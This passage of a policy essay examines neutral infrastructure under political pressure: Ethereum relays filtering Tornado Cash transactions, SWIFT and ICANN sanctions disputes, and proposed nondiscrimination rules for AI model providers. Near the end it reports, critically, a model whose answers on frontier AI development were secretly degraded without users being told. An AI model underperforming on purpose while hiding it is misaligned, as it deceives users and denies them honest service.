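Deposits create a new risk when somebody else controls the channel through which the parties send their numbers. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) points out that if an operator holds up a reveal until after the deadline, the system cannot distinguish this from a deliberate refusal, and an honest party may pay the penalty. A fair draw therefore needs a neutral network, and Ethereum shows that one is hard to provide.

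### Ethereum and the sanctions of 2022

Ethereum follows Buterin's rules closely. Every 12 seconds its software picks a *validator*, a participant who has put up a deposit, to add the next block of transactions to the ledger. The software is public, anyone can check a block, and no rule specifies who may use the network.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Each user deposits the same sum with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can later withdraw that sum to a new account. North Korean hackers had used it after stealing more than $600 million from a blockchain project called Ronin. The program ran by itself and nobody could switch it off, so the Treasury could only forbid Americans to deal with it.

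The program kept working, but its website went offline, and Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the USDC that the program held. Deposits and withdrawals fell from 16,347 in July 2022 to 1,630 in October, according to *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023).

The sanctions also affected which transactions got into blocks. Most validators get their blocks from companies called *builders*, which bid for the validator's slot through *relays*. The validator sees the price of each bid but cannot see the block's contents until it has signed. The designers hoped this would make censorship harder, since nobody could press validators to leave out transactions they could not see. But builders and relays can see the contents, and there are far fewer of them than validators.

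Wahrstätter and colleagues studied all 443,831 blocks that validators added between 15 September, when the network changed to this system, and 15 November 2022. A relay run by the company Flashbots delivered 46% of them. It filtered out Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals, and none of its blocks contained one. On the second-largest relay, which did not filter, 3.6% of blocks did. At that rate, the Flashbots relay would have carried about 7,300 such blocks.

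The 46% is the share of blocks that came through an operator who filtered. Operators removed transactions from a much smaller share, because most blocks would have had no Tornado Cash transactions anyway. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to filter let some sanctioned transactions through, often because it was slow to update its list.

The 46% figure is an average that includes early weeks when few validators used relays, so the peak was higher. Daily figures from the tracking site MEV Watch showed filtering relays handling 80% of blocks in November 2022 and 27% by May 2023, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023). In a 2026 reading from MEV Watch, the relays it classes as filtering made about 16% of deliveries, which is only a rough guide to their share of blocks because several relays often deliver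 the same block. MEV Watch also campaigns against filtering and decides for itself which relays count as filtering.

Even at its peak, the filtering delayed transactions rather than preventing them. If 80% of blocks exclude a transaction, each new block has a one-in-five chance of including it, so it gets in after five blocks on average, or about a minute. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for Tornado Cash transactions rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November, though part of the increase came from the new system, which also slowed ordinary transactions. A short wait hardly matters to somebody moving savings, but it matters a great deal to somebody bidding in an auction that is about to close or revealing a number before a deadline.

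The delay could have become a ban if most validators had also rejected other people's blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. Wahrstätter and colleagues proved that no network of this kind can withstand direct censorship by more than half of its validators. Ethereum avoided this because few operators, if any, rejected such blocks.

Economists found that the law affected some operators much more than others. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) report in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* that large builders began to exclude Tornado Cash transactions after August 2023, when a court upheld the sanctions. Two builders then made more than half of the blocks that still included them. Validators barely changed their behaviour. The two largest, which together added about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, although those blocks paid 15 to 23% less in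 fees, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025).

The economists ruled out money and technical difficulty and concluded that the large validators acted on principle. But they did not ask the validators, and some operators may have been outside the reach of American law. Still, there is other evidence that money was not the motive. Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, trained software to predict which blocks contained sanctioned transactions. The predictions depended heavily on which relay and builder were involved and very little on the extra revenue the block's maker could extract. Boss and Bodó describe getting a sanctioned transaction into a block as a matter of timing and luck. In their view, both neutrality and compliance suffered because the filtering delayed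 payments without keeping them off the ledger.

Buterin's rules did not prevent this, because the operators broke no rule. Outsiders could check every block, but a block that leaves out a valid payment is still valid. Ethereum's rules limited what a block could contain but let operators choose which valid payments to include. Because the operators had this choice and were subject to law, neutral rules did not lead to neutral treatment.

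Ethereum's developers plan to close this gap in an upgrade expected in 2027. *EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, proposes that a committee of validators list the pending transactions they have seen, and that the next block include them. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that somebody could bribe the whole committee to omit a transaction for less than €2 per block, because no member loses anything by leaving it off. They would instead make each builder publish what it leaves out, and make the next builder include it or lose the entire reward for the block. They estimate that this would make lasting censorship about ten times as expensive. They assume that every operator will accept any profitable bribe, which looks too pessimistic if the large validators really did act on principle. Still, it seems unwise for a system to depend on their principles, because operators can change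 their minds or sell their businesses.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that code of this kind is not property the government can block. It is less clear whether users came back. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found no rebound on three networks up to June 2025, but the data company Bitquery found a quick recovery in Ethereum records that run later. Three months after the sanctions ended may have been too soon to see a recovery.

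Better rules for blocks would also not affect the tokens that run on the network. Many people use Ethereum to hold digital dollars, and the companies that issue these can freeze them even if the network would process a transfer. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counted about $1.41 billion of frozen USDT and $108 million of frozen USDC, the two dollar tokens it studied. Over 94% of the freezes had no matching public listing by the US sanctions office.

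### What institutions need besides good rules

People have to run even a well-designed mechanism, so its neutrality also depends on their circumstances. The record of Ethereum's relays, which are small intermediaries, shows what can go wrong.

An intermediary that competes with its customers has a reason to favour itself. Flashbots and another relay company, bloXroute, both build blocks and pass on other builders' blocks, so they handle their rivals' bids. The usual protection is to keep the intermediary out of any business that depends on its services. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the network's development, promises in its mandate not to build consumer apps, favour particular companies or certify projects. These promises are self-imposed, but the foundation also commits to keeping its work public, which gives outsiders some way to judge it.

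Secure funding protects an intermediary from pressure by its funders. Ethereum's design gives relays no income, and *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* warned that this left them with little incentive to behave well. BloXroute's founder said his company could afford to lose money on block building because it earned money elsewhere. A company like this may drop the service, or run it to favor the business that pays for it. An endowment would avoid this, as would a fee that all users pay at a rate set in advance, because no single payer could threaten to withdraw.

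Audits catch failures that honest rules and good intentions do not prevent. In October 2022 a builder noticed that a relay called Manifold was not checking the payments that builders promised to validators. The builder submitted blocks with false payment figures, and 184 of them got onto the ledger, so the builder kept the money and the validators got nothing. Manifold had not favoured anyone on purpose, but nobody had tested whether it did its job. An auditor would also look for deliberate favours, which are harder to find because people hide them.

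The last support is a real option to leave, which stops an intermediary from exploiting people who depend on it. Validators could drop a filtering relay by changing a setting, and many did. The Flashbots relay's share of blocks fell from more than half at the start of 2023 to 23% by the end of March. When leaving is easy, continued use is also better evidence of trust. A bank that dislikes SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, cannot leave as easily.

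Leaving Ethereum is harder than switching relays. The Ethereum Foundation insists on open code so that dissatisfied users can copy the software and run their own version, and it wants the network to keep working even if the foundation disappeared. But a new version is worth little unless other users move to it too. The foundation acknowledges that many attempts to create alternative stewards have died out.

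## What happened when governments pressed earlier neutral systems?

People seldom leave a network like Ethereum, because much of its value to them comes from its other users. Those users also attract newcomers, so traffic between rivals tends to collect on one network. A government with power over that network can use that power against people who never agreed to its rule.

### How shared systems become hubs

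Suppose 100 banks want to send one another payment instructions. If every pair sets up its own secure line, they need 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 lines. If each bank connects to a shared hub, they need only 100. A new bank would have to open 100 lines without the hub, but only one with it. Once it joins the hub, all the other members can reach it without setting up new lines.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a network hub's advantages build up. Newcomers prefer the best-connected hub, which makes it even better connected. A competing hub has to offer something better and also persuade many members to move at about the same time.

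Banks founded SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between them, to stop one firm from controlling a service they all needed. People now propose neutral infrastructure in AI for a similar purpose. Banks used to send instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped others would adopt it. Other banks worried about depending on a competitor, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between London and New York.

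SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Connecting each of them directly to every other would take about 60 million lines. SWIFT also lost much of its freedom to choose its members. After it turned away La Poste, the French postal service, the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network, much as railways and telephone companies must serve all comers. This made SWIFT fairer, but it also brought in more institutions that would come to depend on it.

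### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman argue that companies build hubs to save money and that states later discover they can exploit them. A state can do this in two ways, without owning any part of the hub. It can read what passes through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut an enemy out of the hub, or threaten to, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

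To press a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it, meaning that the hub's offices, machines or staff are within reach of the state's law. If a hub is spread over several jurisdictions, the states concerned may have to act together. A state also needs domestic institutions to use that jurisdiction, such as courts that enforce subpoenas or an agency that administers sanctions. The United States has such an agency in the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The European Union has jurisdiction over SWIFT's headquarters, but Farrell and Newman point out that it had no comparable agency and could use SWIFT only when its members, prodded by Washington, agreed unanimously on sanctions.

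States used hubs in this way long before computers. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that served world trade, and it planned to use them to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to escape this dependence by developing wireless. States can't do this in every market. Oil has so many buyers and sellers that nobody controls a single point through which all of it must pass.

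The theory exposes a gap in the case for neutral infrastructure. The banks built a system that no bank controlled, but it still had to be located somewhere, within the reach of some government.

### SWIFT

Governments asked SWIFT for its records before they demanded them. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, requested access. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator and telling officials to ask the banks that had sent the messages. It resisted government pressure for most of the 1990s.

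After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's payment records. SWIFT kept a second copy of them in a data centre in Virginia, which made the subpoenas very hard to resist, and it complied in secret. American investigators could then trace payments between third countries as well as payments to and from the United States. Until the New York Times revealed the programme in 2006, most banks had no way to know that SWIFT's promise of confidentiality had a large exception, so anyone who judged its neutrality from its published rules would have been wrong.

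European politicians objected, and SWIFT rearranged its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed there. Washington then needed the EU's consent, which it got in 2010 after lobbying by Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, and other senior officials. Farrell and Newman think that the leading European politicians quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the Americans shared what they found.

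Governments then used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance nuclear weapons. In February a Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. In March the EU, which was also worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT cut them off, and its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations. In January 2016 the EU took many of the banks off its list, and SWIFT reconnected them.

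In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT again, while the EU wanted the Iranian banks to stay connected. SWIFT suspended some of them in November. In its guide *Swift and sanctions*, SWIFT says that it is neutral, cannot choose which country's sanctions to follow, and must obey EU law as a Belgian company. But EU law did not require the 2018 suspension. SWIFT calls the suspension "regrettable" and says it was meant to protect the stability of the financial system. The American threat seems a more likely reason.

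Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 put the two governments on the same side again. The EU adopted a regulation on 1 March, and SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March, three Belarusian banks on 20 March and more banks in June. In its announcement, SWIFT (2022) called itself a "politically neutral cooperative". Gex and Vives (2022), in *Sanctions against Russia*, written for the French central bank, explain that SWIFT removes a bank by deleting its identifier code from a register, so that the bank can no longer send or receive messages. They add that SWIFT's neutrality prevents it from imposing its own sanctions but not from carrying out those the law requires.

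The cut was painful but incomplete. According to the European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023), disconnected banks could still confirm payments for lawful trade by paper, fax or email if no other sanctions prevented it, though this is slower and both sides have to use the same method. The Standard Club, a shipping insurer, told its members that the EU also spared Sberbank and Gazprombank at first because they handled payments for the oil and gas that Europe relied on. This partly supports the central claim for neutral infrastructure, since the EU held back where cutting off a rival would have hurt itself, but it did so because it needed gas rather than because it needed SWIFT.

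### ICANN and the Russian domains

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California non-profit that coordinates the names and numbers computers use to find one another. When someone looks up a Russian web address for the first time, their computer may have to query a *root server* to find the directory for names ending in .ru. The root servers all use one file, the root zone, which lists every such ending. If an ending were missing from that file, most people could not find anything under it.

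The internet's root zone file, which lists endings such as Iran's .ir, looks like an ideal chokepoint. In 2014, victims of terrorist attacks and their families tried to seize the endings of Iran, Syria and North Korea to collect on court judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) because of the harm to third parties. According to Judge Henderson's opinion, ICANN at the time recommended changes to who managed a country's ending, the US Commerce Department approved them, and the American company Verisign entered them in the file. The government told the court that its part was largely symbolic and that no government should control the system, "including our own". It gave up the role in October 2016.

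The American government did not interfere with the root zone, but it was much less restrained about surveillance. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game for us", and the agency collected data from American technology companies, undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet.

On 28 February 2022, four days into Russia's invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov (2022) asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, help cancel the certificates that secure Russian websites, and shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that this would curb propaganda. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused on 2 March. In his letter, quoted at length in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*, he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting alone would permanently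 damage trust in the system. When a country's domain ending is involved, ICANN normally checks requests that come from within that country. Ten days after Marby's letter, SWIFT cut off the Russian banks.

### What differed

SWIFT had to obey the EU's order. Fedorov could only make a request of ICANN, because Ukraine had no authority over a Californian company. The United States did have authority over ICANN but gave no order, so ICANN's refusal shows only how it responds to a request. ICANN had complied with US sanctions in the past, and people in sanctioned countries lost websites as a result, according to *Human rights law calls for an open internet*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19.

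The two organisations also govern themselves differently, though it is less clear that this mattered. SWIFT's shareholders elect its 25 directors, and the central banks of the G-10 countries oversee the organisation. SWIFT also lists the central banks of Russia and China as members of a wider forum on its oversight. Membership gave Russia information about SWIFT but no say over an EU regulation. ICANN makes its rules through long public discussions among companies, engineers, users and governments, so it had no quick way to decide on sanctions. It also had to consider its own survival, because some governments already wanted to give its work to a United Nations body. Völkerrechtsblog's *More than Names and Numbers* (2022) reports a commentator's view that granting Ukraine's request would have been "institutional suicide".

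SWIFT can disconnect a single bank, but ICANN can only remove a whole country's domain ending, such as .ru. In *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022), about three dozen people and organisations, most of them specialists in running the internet, examined each of Ukraine's requests. They concluded that removing .ru would mainly hurt Russian-speaking civilians, since the Russian military was unlikely to rely on foreign servers. Shutting down the root servers inside Russia would achieve nothing, because anyone can set up another with a copy of the public file they all use. Russia would probably have started its own root, and other countries might have followed.

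Leaving SWIFT is much harder than leaving ICANN's root zone. Russia built its own messaging system, but the system is useful abroad only if foreign banks also join it. A country can copy the root zone by itself in an afternoon, so ICANN has power only as long as people choose to use its file, and punishing a country would give them a reason to stop.

The signatories supported some exceptions to the internet's neutrality. They proposed a public list of military and propaganda sites that network operators could choose to block, as they already do with senders of spam. ICANN's founding chief executive and a serving member of its board were among the signatories.

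RIPE NCC, the Dutch association that registers internet addresses for Europe and the Middle East, is a useful third case because, like SWIFT, it is subject to EU law. Ukraine asked it to withdraw Russian networks' addresses, and it refused, citing its neutrality. But the Dutch government regards the registration of an address as an economic resource, so RIPE NCC had to freeze the registrations of sanctioned Russians. They could keep using their addresses but could not transfer them or get more. The EU later exempted resources needed for electronic communication, and in May 2023 the Dutch authorities confirmed that this covered internet addresses (Fragkouli, 2023, *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*).

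RIPE NCC stayed mostly neutral because the Dutch government chose not to give it further orders, though it could have. NL Times' *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic* reports that from September 2022 the European Commission repeatedly asked the Netherlands whether sanctions required it to block internet providers in occupied Ukraine. More than a year after the invasion, the Dutch government decided that they did not.

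SWIFT and ICANN differed in law, governance and technology, so comparing them cannot show which difference decided the outcome. Farrell and Newman, whose evidence comes from finance and the internet, call their study a "plausibility probe". Comparing SWIFT before and after 2001 is more informative. It refused to share data in 1992 but shared it after 2001, even though its owners and business were much the same. The main changes were the subpoenas and the political pressure after the September 11 attacks. This history and RIPE NCC's experience suggest that law mattered most, although in 2018 the threat of a foreign sanction worked without any order from SWIFT's home government.

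### The prosecutor's email

Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the United States rarely used its internet companies to cut people off, because it lacked some of the means and had written exceptions into its sanctions so that people in countries such as Iran could stay online. Events at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, have since made this restraint look more like a choice than a lack of means.

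In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, as Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* (2026) recounts. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that in early 2026 the company apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case, but maintained that the court decided which users had access.

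The report and the denial can both be true, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while someone at either organisation switched off one man's account. Who did it matters for judging Microsoft but matters less to the court. American companies face penalties for serving a sanctioned person, so the account would have been at risk either way.

The sanctions soon reached other officials and other services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, lost his Visa card and his access to Amazon and Airbnb. He called this a "civil death", according to IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026). European banks enforced the American sanctions on him in Europe because they feared American fines. Guillou pointed out that a single American link in a chain of services can block the whole chain. Similarly, in 2022, Ethereum operators who feared the same sanctions office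 filtered payments that the network's rules allowed.

The International Criminal Court stopped using Microsoft's software, as Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported in September, and moved to openDesk, a German alternative. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. American companies and banks have 180 days before the ban on dealing with it takes effect. Until then they may provide email, web hosting and video calls under a special licence, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). The legal scholar Peter Harrell thinks the licence is meant to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for independence from American technology. If he is right, the threat of Europeans leaving American providers has made the court's email safer.

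### Other countries find their own chokepoints

When Farrell and Newman set out their theory, they expected the targets of this kind of pressure to isolate themselves, build alternatives or find levers of their own. By 2025 China had found a lever. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into chips and data centres, and it has restricted exports of them. Both conditions of the theory hold, because the refineries are in China and the Chinese government can refuse an export licence. *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) argues that the United States, which had exploited chokepoints almost alone for two decades, is now subject to the same kind of pressure. It takes the trade framework that Washington announced with China in June 2025 as the turning point.

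Countries that control few chokepoints have begun to respond together. In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon and that middle powers should cooperate against this. The next month, the journalist Ezra Klein traced Carney's analysis to the idea of weaponized interdependence in his introduction to an interview with Farrell.

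Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI. Most countries cannot build the whole chain from chips to models, and accepting dependence would leave them open to threats. The essay recommends that like-minded countries agree to guarantee one another access, on the model of the International Energy Agency, whose members have promised since the 1970s to hold emergency oil reserves and to act together if supplies fail. No such agreement exists for AI, though there are smaller deals, such as a 2025 framework under which the United Arab Emirates would get a large data centre in France and both countries would keep "virtual data embassies" on each other's soil. Buying equipment is not enough to avoid dependence. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies, which are subject to American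 law, run key parts of it.

Alternatives are hard to build when a system is valuable because many others use it. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a separate channel for trade with Iran, and it handled one transaction before they closed it in 2023. The ICC changed its office software much more easily. Its new software, openDesk, uses open standards, so the court can still exchange email and documents with people who use Microsoft's products.

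### When neutrality held

Intermediaries could refuse a government that had no legal power over them, as SWIFT did in 1992 and ICANN did in 2022. When a government had that power, the outcome depended on whether it had a reason to hold back, and the intermediary's commitment to neutrality made little difference. The United States left the root zone alone because it thought an open internet served its interests. The EU spared two Russian banks to protect its gas supply. This kind of restraint can end when interests change, as it did in Khan's case. A written exemption, like the one for electronic communication, is more durable because officials have to change the law to get around it.

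Neutrality was also safer when a government would have ruined the chokepoint by using it, because users would have left. That protected ICANN, since anyone can copy the root zone, and it would protect any hub whose members could rebuild it without asking one another first. It does not protect against surveillance, because people who do not know that a government is reading their messages have no reason to leave. SWIFT had readable records in Virginia, and nothing stopped the Treasury from getting them, whereas a hub that cannot read its own traffic has much less to hand over.

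SWIFT's history suggests that spreading a hub across several countries can make it more vulnerable to pressure. SWIFT was exposed to both European and American pressure. In 2018 Europe's opposition did not protect the Iranian banks, because the United States could threaten SWIFT without Europe's help. An intermediary with assets in two countries gives each of them something to threaten. It is safer only if neither country can get what it wants alone, for example if cutting off a member requires keys from trustees in both countries.

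## Who should get access to the most capable AI models, and on what terms?

European regulators forced SWIFT to open its network, but the companies that make frontier models have no such duty. They choose their own customers, and since June 2026 the American government has influenced their choices.

### A duty to treat customers alike

Programs that summarise contracts or write software often run on an AI model owned by another company. The program's developer pays the model's owner to answer requests sent through an API (application programming interface). The owner may also sell a competing program or have invested in one. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that this conflict of interest calls for a *nondiscrimination rule*, a legal duty to serve similarly placed customers on the same terms.

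The market they want to regulate has few sellers. They cite estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result, but unless the estimates are badly wrong, three companies dominate the market.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant used Anthropic's model Claude by default. In April 2025 Windsurf was earning about $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. In May the press reported that they had agreed. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off its access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said the company was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told a conference that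 it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code.

Windsurf lost some users to competitors over its planned sale to OpenAI, which then fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion for Windsurf's leaders and a licence to its technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf's users could choose among more than 20 models, including Anthropic's. In January 2026 Anthropic extended its restrictions to a customer's customer when it stopped Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, an independent coding tool.

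The draft bill in *AI Neutrality* would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. Providers could not favor their own subsidiaries or any company they have invested in. For example, OpenAI, whose start-up fund backs the legal software company Harvey, could not give Harvey better service than Harvey's competitors. Providers also could not tie a model to an unrelated product, charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's confidential information to compete with it.

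Another clause would stop providers from giving their affiliates priority for scarce compute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, has found a similar case, in which a large cloud company moved a start-up down the queue for chips to serve a partner that made AI models. Providers could still charge more for faster service if every similar customer could buy it. They would have to publish their prices, service levels and policies on refusing service.

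The law has long put duties like these on *common carriers*, businesses that must serve anyone who accepts their standard terms. English courts have applied a similar duty to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act to stop railroads from charging favoured shippers less, and in 1934 it put the same duty on telephone companies. Ramzanali and Rajan modelled their main clause on the 1934 law. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made large telephone companies sell data processing through separate subsidiaries, because rival data processors depended on their lines. Net neutrality rules extend the idea to internet providers, but an appeals court struck down the FCC's latest version in January 2025, holding that existing law did not permit it. The ruling supports the preference in *AI Neutrality* for a new statute over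 an agency rule.

### Discrimination that customers cannot see

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect an AI provider's favouritism to be harder to spot than a railroad's, which showed up in its bills. They look at the sale of *inference*, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. A provider could hold back a rival without changing its posted price by answering the rival's requests more slowly, rejecting more of them at busy times, accepting less text in each one, or giving the rival new features later. Customers cannot see their place in the queue, and the provider can always cite capacity or safety as the reason.

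Small differences in reliability and speed add up when an AI agent makes many requests in a row. If an agent needs 40 answers to finish a job, at least one request will fail in 33% of jobs when the failure rate is 1%, and in 55% when it is 2%. If each answer takes 2.5 seconds instead of 2, the job takes 100 seconds instead of 80. Besanson and Celani also cite economic research on why a gatekeeper might not shut rivals out completely. A wide choice of programs attracts users to its system, so it may earn the most by keeping rivals "living but not thriving".

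Under one proposal, an auditor would compare the service a model provider gives its own products with the service it gives outside customers in the same region, on the same tier and under the same load. The auditor would look at figures such as the response times of the slowest 5% of requests and the share of requests rejected. A gap of more than 15% that lasted seven days would count against the provider unless it had a documented reason. The auditor would have to allow for innocent causes, such as the provider's own product running in the same data centre as the model. The provider would also have to keep records of how its models choose between outside services, since an assistant that books travel could steer people towards a partner without telling them. These rules would apply only to a provider that competes with its own customers and that they cannot easily replace.

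The essay offers a test but no evidence that any provider has failed it. Because the threshold is published, a provider can stay just below it, so a gap of 14% could last for years. The bigger limitation is that the test measures only speed and failures, so it would miss a provider that makes the answers worse.

In June 2026 Anthropic did this on a small scale. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, passed risky questions about hacking and biology to a less powerful model and told the user. But the system card, a technical document published with the model, also described a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes this passage and points out that the launch announcement left out the restriction. The model still replied to such requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were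 "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company said it feared speeding up other developers who might lack "commensurate safeguards". Anthropic told Fortune that the method avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. A user who sees a refusal can reword the request or use another account.

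After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its apology to Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and says he would rather it had dropped the restriction altogether. Secrecy had made the problem much larger than 0.03%, because anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning had to wonder whether the restriction was the cause. Many ordinary software companies now train small models, so the worry extended beyond big laboratories. A visible restriction is better than a hidden one, but Anthropic relies heavily on Claude for its own AI research, so limiting other people's frontier research also protects its lead, whatever the motive. Critics found the hidden limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, and they would have had much more trouble finding one at a company that disclosed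 nothing.

### Objections to a neutrality rule

Providers sometimes need to refuse people, such as criminals who want help with hacking, so the draft bill makes exceptions for security threats, illegal activity and companies under the control of foreign adversaries. The wording needs work, because one clause, presumably meant to let providers block fraud, says only that the law does not require them to. Refusals are harder to judge when a provider has both safety and self-interested reasons for them, as with Fable. A regulator could ask whether the provider had published the restriction, whether it depended on what customers did rather than who they were, and whether the provider's own affiliates had to follow it. A company with honest safety reasons should be able to pass this test, though for frontier research it would have to accept limits on its own staff.

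Economists also worry that a company may invest less in building something it must then share with rivals. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in *Trinko* (2004), when it refused to hold the telephone company Verizon liable under antitrust law for serving rivals badly. A neutrality rule is milder than forced sharing because a provider can still set its own prices, as long as it charges similar customers the same.

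The mildness of an equal-treatment rule is also a weakness, because a provider can follow the rule and still drive its competitors out of business. Suppose a provider charges every coding tool, including its own, $25 a month per user for its model, and sells its own tool for $20. Independent tools that match that price lose $5 a month on each user. The provider's own tool makes the same loss on paper, but the $25 only moves from one of the company's accounts to another. If answering a user's requests costs the company $8 a month, it makes $12 on each user of its tool.

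It is also unclear which customers count as similar. *AI Neutrality* says its rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but the draft bill does not define "similarly situated". Anthropic's lawyers would say that a company about to join OpenAI is in a different position from an independent start-up. Freight was easier to compare, yet regulators and courts spent decades working out which shippers were alike.

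Some investors think competition makes the rule unnecessary, because a rival with a better model will soon replace any company that abuses its lead. OpenAI's fall from half the market at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later gives this view some support. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that customers may face a "serial monopoly", in which one leader after another briefly has control, and that a few months can be enough to ruin a start-up. Windsurf survived because it could offer other companies' models, which suggests that competition limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

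The rule's most serious gap, as a check on the concentration of power, is that it covers only models a company offers to others. A company could comply by keeping its best model for itself, and that kind of exclusive access makes a seizure of power easier. The rule would protect start-ups from their suppliers, which is worth doing, but it would not require companies to give anyone access to frontier models.

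Under the bill, providers would also not have to serve anyone on a federal list of national security risks, so an official could remove a company's protection by adding it to such a list. In 2026 the American government put Anthropic on one of these lists.

### The government as gatekeeper

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. This was a sensible precaution, but it broke Buterin's first rule because Anthropic chose the recipients by name.

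The government soon wanted a say in such decisions. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, announced agreements with several developers to examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and to choose the next "trusted partners" with officials. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that a draft the administration rejected in May had allowed 90 days, and that some in the industry had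 wanted 14.

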